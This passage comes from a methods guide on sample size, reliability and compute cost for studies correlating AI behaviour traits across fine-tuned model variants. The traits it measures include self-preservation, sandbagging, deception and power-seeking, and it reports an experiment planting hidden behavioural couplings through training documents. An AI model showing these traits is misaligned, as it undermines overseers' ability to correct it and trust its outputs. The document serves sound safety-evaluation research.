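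With eight base models, the correlations between their averages are also imprecise. The table gives three examples, calculated from the published averages.

| Pair of behaviours | Correlation across eight base models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and discrimination | 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Sycophancy and anti-human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Hallucination and deception | 0.62 | −0.15 to 0.92 |

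Anti-human sentiment is the closest of the eight behaviours to power-seeking, because one sixth of its questions concern acquiring power. Its correlation with sycophancy depends heavily on Ministral, falling from 0.78 to 0.60 without that model. The rank correlation across all eight base models is 0.55. Neither 0.60 nor 0.55 is significant with so few base models.

Domingues and colleagues didn't run a separate component analysis for each dataset, because eight variants are too few. They did report how well each behaviour's ranking of the base models agreed with the overall ranking. For deception, this rank correlation ranged from −0.19 for insecure code to 0.90 for incorrect science answers. Chance could explain nearly all of that range, because if the true value were 0.65 for every dataset, 95% of results from eight models would fall between about −0.1 and 0.9. The low correlation for insecure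 code is therefore weak evidence that it affects deception differently from the other datasets.

The way LoRA adapters work may also encourage a shared component. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 18 models that replaced the output of adapters for four traits with a constant, each adapter's output for an average input. The adapters kept 88% of their effect on the traits, with an interval of 83% to 92% from resampling the models. If harmful fine-tuning also acts largely as a constant push, it could change answers to many kinds of questions, and a base model that responds strongly to the push would score high on many behaviours. The experiment didn't test correlations between traits, so this is only a possible explanation.

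### Released models from nine providers

Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours using 904 scenarios, with higher scores for better behaviour. Of the 666 pairs of behaviours, 95.3% had a positive correlation. The correlations averaged 0.54 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.94. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

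Models from the same provider had similar scores. On the five-point scale, Anthropic's three models scored between 4.33 and 4.66, and Mistral's three between 2.92 and 3.16. The published overall scores give an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for providers. If individual behaviours cluster this strongly, the 24 models provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

#### The defence of a small sample

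Petrova and Burden acknowledge that having fewer models than behaviours rules out the standard tests of whether a sample is adequate for factor analysis. They argue that the factor is still robust because the first component is larger than chance would produce and explains most of the variance, nearly all the correlations are positive, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the behaviours measure one thing, is 0.978.

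These indicators all come from the same correlations, so they are not independent. For standardised scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives alpha when R is the average correlation and K is the number of behaviours. An average correlation of 0.54 across 37 behaviours gives the reported alpha of 0.978. It also means that the first component must explain at least 55% of the variance. The defence therefore rests mainly on the high average correlation, which is good evidence against pure chance but does not show whether the models are independent or why the behaviours correlate.

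The researchers suggest that the factor may exist because developers train for many kinds of good behaviour at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much lower average, 0.107, across OpenAI's models, which loosely supports this explanation. Their evaluations were different, but one would expect a gap this large if differences between developers produce much of the shared pattern.

#### Specific findings with wide intervals

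The specific findings are less certain than the general factor. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be in tension with general alignment. Even if the 24 models were independent, the 95% interval for that loading would run from −0.49 to 0.30. The data therefore show that self-preservation is less closely tied to the factor than most behaviours are, but not that it is negatively correlated with the factor.

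The direction of the supposed tension is also unclear. The researchers take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models are less self-preserving. But in their scoring example, a model gets the top mark for supporting its own kill switch. On that scale, a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are slightly more self-preserving.

They also compared the general factor with a capability index for 19 of the models. The correlation was 0.72, so they estimate that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. The interval for the correlation is 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could explain anywhere from 16% to 78%.

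Multiplying the loadings for sycophancy (0.885) and power-seeking (0.737) gives a correlation of about 0.65. The interval would be 0.34 to 0.84 with 24 independent models and 0.04 to 0.91 with ten.

The three estimates for this pair or a similar one (0.59, 0.65 and 0.78) are all large by Cohen's standards. But each comes from an unusually varied population of models that researchers deliberately pushed to extremes or that came from different developers. A team planning a study of ordinary variants of one base model shouldn't assume a correlation of 0.6, because it would then train only 20 variants and have about a 25% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

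### Why a shared factor appears before single pairs are clear

A few dozen models can show that many traits share a factor because the first component combines information from every pair. Its size is measured by an eigenvalue, which is the component's share of the variance multiplied by the number of traits. With p traits and an average correlation of r̄, this is at least

1 + (p − 1) × r̄

For the 37 behaviours in Petrova and Burden, the formula gives a minimum of 20.4 for the largest eigenvalue, and the actual value was 22.28. They compared it with the largest eigenvalues of random datasets of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis, and 95% of those were below 5.34.

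By the formula, an average correlation of 0.12 is enough to reach 5.34, whereas a single pair needs a true correlation of 0.55 for 24 models to detect it reliably. The difference arises because chance errors largely cancel in the average. If all the behaviours were unrelated, the observed correlation for one pair would have a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.008 for the average over 666 pairs.

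The general factor would probably still be detectable even if the 24 models were equivalent to only ten independent ones. Random data for ten models would produce a largest eigenvalue of around 9, far below the observed 22.28.

However, this comparison only shows that the behaviours are not all unrelated. Suppose every pair had a true correlation of 0.54. With 24 independent models, 95% of the observed correlations would fall between about 0.17 and 0.77, and the lowest and highest of the 666 would typically be near −0.1 and 0.86. The observed range of −0.26 to 0.94 is wider, so some pairs probably do differ in their true correlations. But two pairs with observed correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 could easily have the same true correlation.

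#### How many models factor analysis needs

Textbook rules for factor analysis recommend at least 100 to 250 observations. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, tested whether fewer could be enough. Geneticists face a problem similar to that of researchers comparing model variants. They measure many animals from each inbred strain and average the results, so each strain is one accurately measured observation, but a study may have fewer than 30 strains.

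A simulation study tested samples of 10, 20, 30 and 50 observations, with 10 to 40 measured variables and two or four factors. It drew 100 samples for each combination and used the congruence coefficient to compare the recovered factors with the true ones. Recovery was good in most conditions, but it dropped sharply below about 20 observations and was worse with four factors than with two. The number of variables hardly mattered, so measuring more traits doesn't make up for having too few variants.

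These results depend on high communalities. A variable's communality is the share of its variance that the common factors explain, and it was about 0.8 to 0.9 in the simulations. A score's communality can't exceed its reliability, because factors can't explain random error. The invented study's sycophancy and power-seeking scores have reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.44, so their communalities would be below the simulated range.

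The three studies of language models only partly meet the conditions. In Petrova and Burden, the general factor explains at least 80% of the variance for only eight of the 37 behaviours, and 5% for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). The three factors in Hunter and colleagues explain about half the variance on average. Domingues and colleagues come closest, with three components that explain 91% of the variance. However, their effective sample size of about 12 is below the size at which recovery starts to deteriorate.

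Having fewer models than traits also limits the choice of method. Maximum-likelihood factor analysis, which Hunter and colleagues used for their full groups, needs the inverse of the correlation matrix, as Preacher and MacCallum explain. That inverse doesn't exist when there are more variables than observations. In *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, Jung, Seo and Park (2020) tested two alternatives that make the calculation possible, unweighted least squares and regularised factor analysis, for samples below 50.

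#### Smaller factors and specific behaviours

Estimating smaller factors accurately takes far larger samples than estimating a dominant one. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* reports simulations of tests with one general factor and several smaller ones. The estimated loadings on the smaller factors were accurate with 500 or more observations, but too low with 200 or fewer. The separate components that Domingues and colleagues report for deception and for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and their loadings, are therefore much less certain than the first component.

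A dominant factor also leaves a lot of variation in specific behaviours unexplained. Domingues and colleagues gave their variants a widely used set of eight questions that produces a single misalignment rate. This rate explained 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Of the 1,317 pairs of variants with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, often deception.

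## Dividing a compute budget between more variants and better measurement

A team with money left over can train more variants or ask each variant more questions. At late-2026 prices, fine-tuning a small model on one example costs about as much as asking it one question and grading the answer. Variants trained on 50 examples are therefore cheap enough that the budget is better spent on more variants once each has been asked about 80 questions per trait. It is worth asking thousands of questions of a variant trained on 100,000 examples.

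### The cost model

Suppose a study measures two traits with k questions each. Its total cost is

cost = variants × (training cost + k × cost of one question on each trait)

Let R be the compute needed to train one variant divided by the compute needed to ask it one question on each trait. If R is 1,000, training a variant takes as much compute as asking it 1,000 questions about sycophancy and 1,000 about power-seeking.

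The value of extra questions depends on how noisy one question is compared with the real differences between variants. Let t be the error variance of a single question divided by the variance of the variants' true values, and assume it is the same for both traits. A test of k questions then has a reliability of k/(k + t). The number of variants needed is roughly proportional to 1 over the product of the two reliabilities, so

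cost is proportional to [(k + t)/k]² × (R + k)

Adding a question to each test raises the cost of a variant by a fraction 1/(R + k) and lowers the number of variants needed by a fraction of about 2t/[k(k + t)]. The total is smallest when these are equal, which gives k² − tk − 2tR = 0, or

k = [t + √(t² + 8tR)] / 2

In the invented study, the error variance is 1,800 for a single question and 9 for an average over 200 questions. If the variants' true values have a standard deviation of 6 points, t is 1,800/36 = 50. With R at 1,000, the best k is (50 + √402,500)/2, or about 342 questions per trait, which gives a reliability of 342/392 = 0.87.

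If training took no compute, R would be 0 and the best k would equal t, which gives a reliability of 0.5. A more reliable test would use more compute than the extra variants it replaced, even though psychologists would consider a reliability of 0.5 poor.

The team doesn't have to use exactly the best k. The next table shows the cost of studying a true correlation of 0.3 when t is 50 and R is about 1,000, using the prices derived below.

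| Questions per trait | Reliability | Variants for 80% power | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 347 | $640 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 194 | $374 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 135 | $284 |
| 342 | 0.87 | 113 | $266 |
| 800 | 0.94 | 97 | $306 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 90 | $472 |

Anything from 200 to 800 questions costs at most 15% more than the minimum.

#### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the variants are independent, that errors in the two scores are unrelated and that new questions are as varied as the old ones. It also assumes that enough questions would remove all the error, but more questions would not remove a judge's bias towards particular variants or, in a study of recipes, seed effects. If these errors are large, the formula overestimates how many questions to use.

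Traits often differ in t. For the ten variants in the invented study, t is about 83 for sycophancy and 257 for power-seeking. The best plan sets the number of questions on each trait, k, so that k(k + t)/t equals the full cost of training and testing a variant, counted in questions. If training costs as much as 2,000 questions, that means about 480 questions on sycophancy and 800 on power-seeking. The study would then need 133 variants and cost about $380. With 200 questions on each trait, it would need 280 variants and cost about $590.

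When a study measures many traits, R is the compute needed to train a variant divided by the compute needed to ask it one question about each trait. Adding traits therefore lowers R, which reduces the best number of questions per trait.

### What training and testing cost

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists current prices for the fine-tuning service that Hunter and colleagues used. Training Qwen3.5-9B costs $1.463 per million tokens, and running it costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $0.807 per million written. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

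Hunter and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens and called the judge twice for each one, once to check that it was relevant to the trait and once to grade it. All other lengths in the table are plausible assumptions.

| Item | Assumed tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one example | 600 | $0.00088 |
| Answering one question | 100 read, 400 written | $0.00035 |
| Two judge calls | 2,000 read, 100 written | $0.00052 |

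A graded answer therefore costs $0.00087, almost exactly as much as a training example. With two traits, R is about half the number of training examples, so R = 1,000 in the worked example corresponds to fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples.

Hunter and colleagues trained each Qwen variant on 50 examples and tested it on 3,683 questions. At these prices, training cost about 4 cents per variant and testing about $3.20. Reinforcement learning cost more, about $1.90 per variant, because the model had to write up to 1,200 answers during training and the judge had to grade them. This was still less than the cost of testing.

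Hunter and colleagues asked about 150 questions per trait. For 24 traits and training that used so little compute (t = 50), the formula gives only 54 questions per trait. A study designed only to correlate traits would have done better with shorter tests and more variants. But Hunter and colleagues wanted to know how training towards each trait changed the others, and for that an extra variant is useful only if it has a new target or dataset.

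In full-scale fine-tuning, by contrast, training costs more than measurement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained on 118,092 Greek examples, using their own machine with eight GPUs. Assuming 850 tokens per example, that is about 100 million tokens, which would cost $118 at Thinking Machines' price for the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same money would buy more than 100,000 graded answers.

#### Pricing a study

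The next table gives the cheapest design for three amounts of training, with t at 50 throughout.

| Training data per variant | Questions per trait | True correlation 0.5 | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, 9B model | 81 | 80 variants, $15 | 226 variants, $42 | 2,051 variants, $380 |
| 2,000 examples, 9B model | 342 | 39 variants, $92 | 113 variants, $266 | 1,029 variants, $2,400 |
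| 118,092 examples, 35B model | 2,340 | 31 variants, $3,800 | 89 variants, $10,900 | 817 variants, $100,000 |

A team that needs only small fine-tuning runs can afford to look for a medium or even a small correlation. But the rows describe different populations of variants. Fine-tuning on 50 examples may also change a model less than fine-tuning on 2,000, and variants that differ less need longer tests. If their true values had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 6, t would be 200 and the $42 study would cost $135.

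The largest cost left out so far is making the datasets. Two hundred variants are close to independent only if they come from about two hundred different datasets. Paying GPT-5.6 Luna to write 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each adds $1.20 per variant, almost as much as the training. If a researcher also spends an hour on each dataset, at $50 an hour, that adds another $50 per variant. The cost of making each dataset belongs in the training cost because the team pays it once per variant. With it included, the best test has about 1,700 questions per trait, even when training uses only 50 examples.

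#### Changing prices

Axios reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026. For a variant trained on 2,000 examples, the cut raised the best number of test questions per trait from about 200 to 342. Judging may become cheaper still with the newer GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, offers for $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written on a discounted tier that the company is winding down. At those prices, the best number rises to about 450.

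Cheaper training favors more variants and fewer questions for each. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented GPU costs $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 at Thinking Machines at the time. Huynh's employer rents out GPUs, and the estimate assumes that working training code already exists and that the GPU stays busy. If training on 2,000 examples cost a quarter as much, the best test would have about 185 questions per trait.

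All these prices are for open-weight models. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning of its own models to new users, and existing users pay $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, about 17 times the price for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Spending the evaluation budget

Once a team has decided how much compute to use for testing each variant, it can divide that compute among more questions, more answers to each question, more prompt wordings or more judges. Messing proposes using a pilot to choose the combination. The team tests a small set of questions under several wordings and judges, uses a statistical model to divide the variance among these sources, and predicts from the results how precise any other combination would be.

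On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Keeping the three judges, using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would take 120 times as many calls as the original setup and cut the error by only another 5%.

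The multiple-choice test MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge, and the questions contributed about 80% of the variance. Messing compared ways of using the same number of calls. The plan based on the pilot added new questions until it had used all 200 in the pool, then varied the wording. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as that plan. At larger budgets, the pilot-based plan had roughly half the error of a plan that asked every question once in one wording and could not use the extra calls.

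These percentages don't carry over directly to a correlation study. Messing wants an accurate average score, so a judge harsher than the others adds error. In a correlation study, judges add error only if they favour some variants over others, and Messing's model leaves out this interaction between judges and the models they grade. A team planning a correlation study should therefore include several variants in its pilot and estimate how much the judges disagree about which variants score higher.

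If the judges disagree a lot, using several of them can help without increasing the number of judge calls. Suppose each judge has its own bias for or against each variant, unrelated between the two traits, and the variance of these biases is 30% of the real variance between variants. With 342 questions per trait and one judge, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.146 + 0.3), or 0.69. If three judges grade a third of the questions each, the last term falls to 0.1 and the reliability rises to 0.80, so the study needs about a quarter fewer variants. Each judge has to grade the same third for every variant, or differences in harshness between judges will add noise.

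Brain-imaging researchers face a similar choice between recruiting more participants and scanning each one for longer. Each participant uses a fixed amount of the budget, as each trained variant does, and longer scans improve the measurement, as more questions do. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, favored longer scans. Under the cost model, better measurement is also the better use of the budget whenever each new subject takes up a lot of it. For variants trained on 50 examples, adding more variants is better.

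### Cheaper substitutes for training

#### Smaller models and shorter runs

Choosing a smaller model may save little money. Thinking Machines charges half as much to train Qwen3.5-4B as Qwen3.5-9B, but more to sample answers from the 4B model. It prices models by the number of parameters they use per token, so Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, costs almost the same as Qwen3.5-9B. The $266 study would cost about $277 with Inkling 2 Small.

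Results from a small model may also not apply to a large one. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between models in the spillover from fine-tuning on examples, so spillover in one model only partly predicts spillover in another. The training recipe may also need to change. One pass through the 50 examples was enough for the Qwen models but had no measurable effect on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which needed three.

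Shortening training runs saves more compute when the runs are long. In one of their recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos replaced 62,562 reasoning examples with a random 15,607, and the average score fell only from 69.5 to 69.0. Given how much their scores varied between seeds, the true difference could be several points. The scores also measure accuracy rather than traits, and a shorter run might well change traits less. A team could check this by training a few variants at both lengths and comparing the spread of their trait scores.

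#### System prompts

A system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation, can push the model towards a trait without training. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover from system prompts had a rank correlation of 0.58 with spillover from fine-tuning on examples and 0.52 with spillover from reinforcement learning. Putting eight examples in the prompt worked about as well for the Qwen model without assistant training (0.67) but badly for the ordinary version (0.16).

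The correlation of 0.58 is less useful than it sounds because drift, the average side effect of the other runs, predicted the fine-tuning results equally well. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of models.

Prompts also save little money compared with small fine-tuning runs. With no training cost and t at 50, detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes 347 prompted versions with 50 questions per trait, which cost about $30. The same study with variants trained on 50 examples costs $42. Prompts mainly save preparation time, since writing an instruction is quicker than building a dataset. That makes them a reasonable way to choose which pairs of traits to study, but the correlation across prompted versions is not an estimate of the correlation across fine-tuned ones.

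Asking a language model to forecast the results takes even less compute but is less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the spillover between all 24 traits from their definitions and test questions. Its best forecasts correlated with the fine-tuning results at about 0.35.

#### Simulated populations

Roberts and colleagues created variants by switching off random neurons, which requires no training. Their program saves which neurons are off in each variant, so the whole test can be run on every one. They tried switching off between 10% and 80% of neurons and recommend 10%, because the correlations they were studying were gone when more than half were off.

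At 10%, though, members may barely differ from the original model. For three of the nine models in their first experiment, the population's outputs were statistically indistinguishable from the unmodified model's. These models date from before 2020 and have at most 355 million parameters, so the method may behave differently in current ones.

Variants that are free to produce can still make a study more expensive if their true scores hardly differ. If the members' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, t would be 450, and the cheapest design would use 347 members and 450 questions per trait. At the same price per question, it would cost about $270, more than six times as much as the study with variants trained on 50 examples.

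### Pilots and stopping rules

The best number of questions, k, depends on t, which a team can estimate only from its own variants. A pilot of 24 variants trained on 2,000 examples each would cost about $56 at the prices above, and its estimate of the variance between variants could be off by a factor of almost two. But when training is the main cost, k grows roughly with the square root of t, so k would be off by at most about 40%, which would add little to the total cost.

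A pilot is far too small to estimate the correlation, and a team that looks at r in the pilot may be tempted to abandon or shrink the study. If the team uses the pilot only to set the number of questions, it can keep the pilot variants in the final sample.

The pilot should also include a repeated run. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one recipe with new seeds, the result invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They recommend running this control before comparing recipes.

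A team can also train fewer variants by working in batches and stopping early if the correlation is already clear. It has to plan this in advance, because testing at the usual 5% threshold halfway through and again at the end gives a false positive rate of about 8%, and each additional test raises it further.

Lowering the significance threshold to 2.9% at both looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. To keep 80% power for a true correlation of 0.3, the team would plan for up to 94 variants and take the first look at 48. If the correlation is 0.3, the study stops at the first look a little under half the time and uses about 73 variants on average, compared with 85 for a fixed design. If there is no correlation, it nearly always uses all 94.

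The plan can limit that loss by including a rule for giving up. With 48 variants, an observed correlation of zero or below already puts 0.3 outside the 95% confidence interval. Studies that stop for success at the first look exaggerate a true correlation of 0.3, because the observed correlation has to reach 0.31 for them to stop. Small studies exaggerate correlations for the same reason. A team that needs a good estimate of the correlation's size should train the full number of variants.

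### Raising one trait directly

A developer who wants to know whether training for one trait will change another can run an experiment instead of building a population of variants. They would train some models towards the first trait, train matched controls, and compare the second trait between the two groups.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on links they had created themselves. They first trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then trained the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the duck style, and tested whether it also began to discourage friendships.

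Across three characters and two base models, the habit that the second stage never mentioned appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It appeared in none of the answers from models that had only read the documents or had only had the second stage of training.

Another control tested whether any further fine-tuning would bring out the habit. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B towards a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, using questions generated in the same way. The untargeted habit then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after training on the behaviour from the documents. This control is much stricter than an untrained base model because it has had the same amount of fine-tuning, so it separates a specific side effect from drift.

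#### How many runs an experiment needs

The main comparison used 18 trained models, one for each combination of three characters, two base models and three training conditions. That was enough because the effects were very large. The error bars cover variation from sampling answers but not from repeating the training with different seeds. Seed variation is still very unlikely to explain a habit that went from 0% to at least 23% in all six cases.

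Ordinary side effects are smaller. Suppose training raises sycophancy by 20 points and power-seeking by 5, a ratio typical of the spillover that Hunter and colleagues measured. If scores from similar runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, including measurement error, the formula for the number of seeds per recipe gives 11 runs per group for 80% power. With 2,000 examples and 342 questions per trait, the 22 runs cost about $52, a fifth as much as the population study for detecting a correlation of 0.3.

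Those 11 runs should use different datasets, not just different seeds. Repeated runs on one dataset measure only that dataset's effect on power-seeking, which might come from an arrogant tone in the example answers rather than from sycophancy. Using several independently written datasets, each with a control that answers the same questions without sycophancy, makes that explanation less likely.

An experiment also gives the direction of an effect. Hunter and colleagues found that training for cooperation made all three of their base models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. A developer planning to train for cooperation can act on that result without knowing how the two traits correlate across other variants.

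#### What a population study adds

Experiments lose their compute advantage when the list of traits is long, because each one measures the effect of a single target trait on the others. Testing each of 24 traits as a target would take 24 groups of 11 runs plus a shared control group, or 275 runs. A population of 113 variants has 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.3 for any one of the 276 pairs of traits, before correcting for multiple tests.

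A tester who wants to use sycophancy as a warning sign of power-seeking still needs to measure both traits across a population of variants. Even if sycophancy training raises power-seeking, most of the variation in power-seeking among real variants could come from something else, so sycophancy might predict it poorly.

The planted links also show a weakness of population studies. After reading the documents about Ducky, a model showed neither habit, so its behaviour gave no sign of the link. A population study would detect such a link only if some of its recipes happened to train the duck style. A system prompt, however, was enough to reveal it. When Hahm and colleagues instructed models that had read the documents to show the targeted habit, the other habit appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, and it never appeared in models that had not read them. A team could therefore test many candidate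 behaviours by prompt first and use its training runs only for those that also produce another behaviour.
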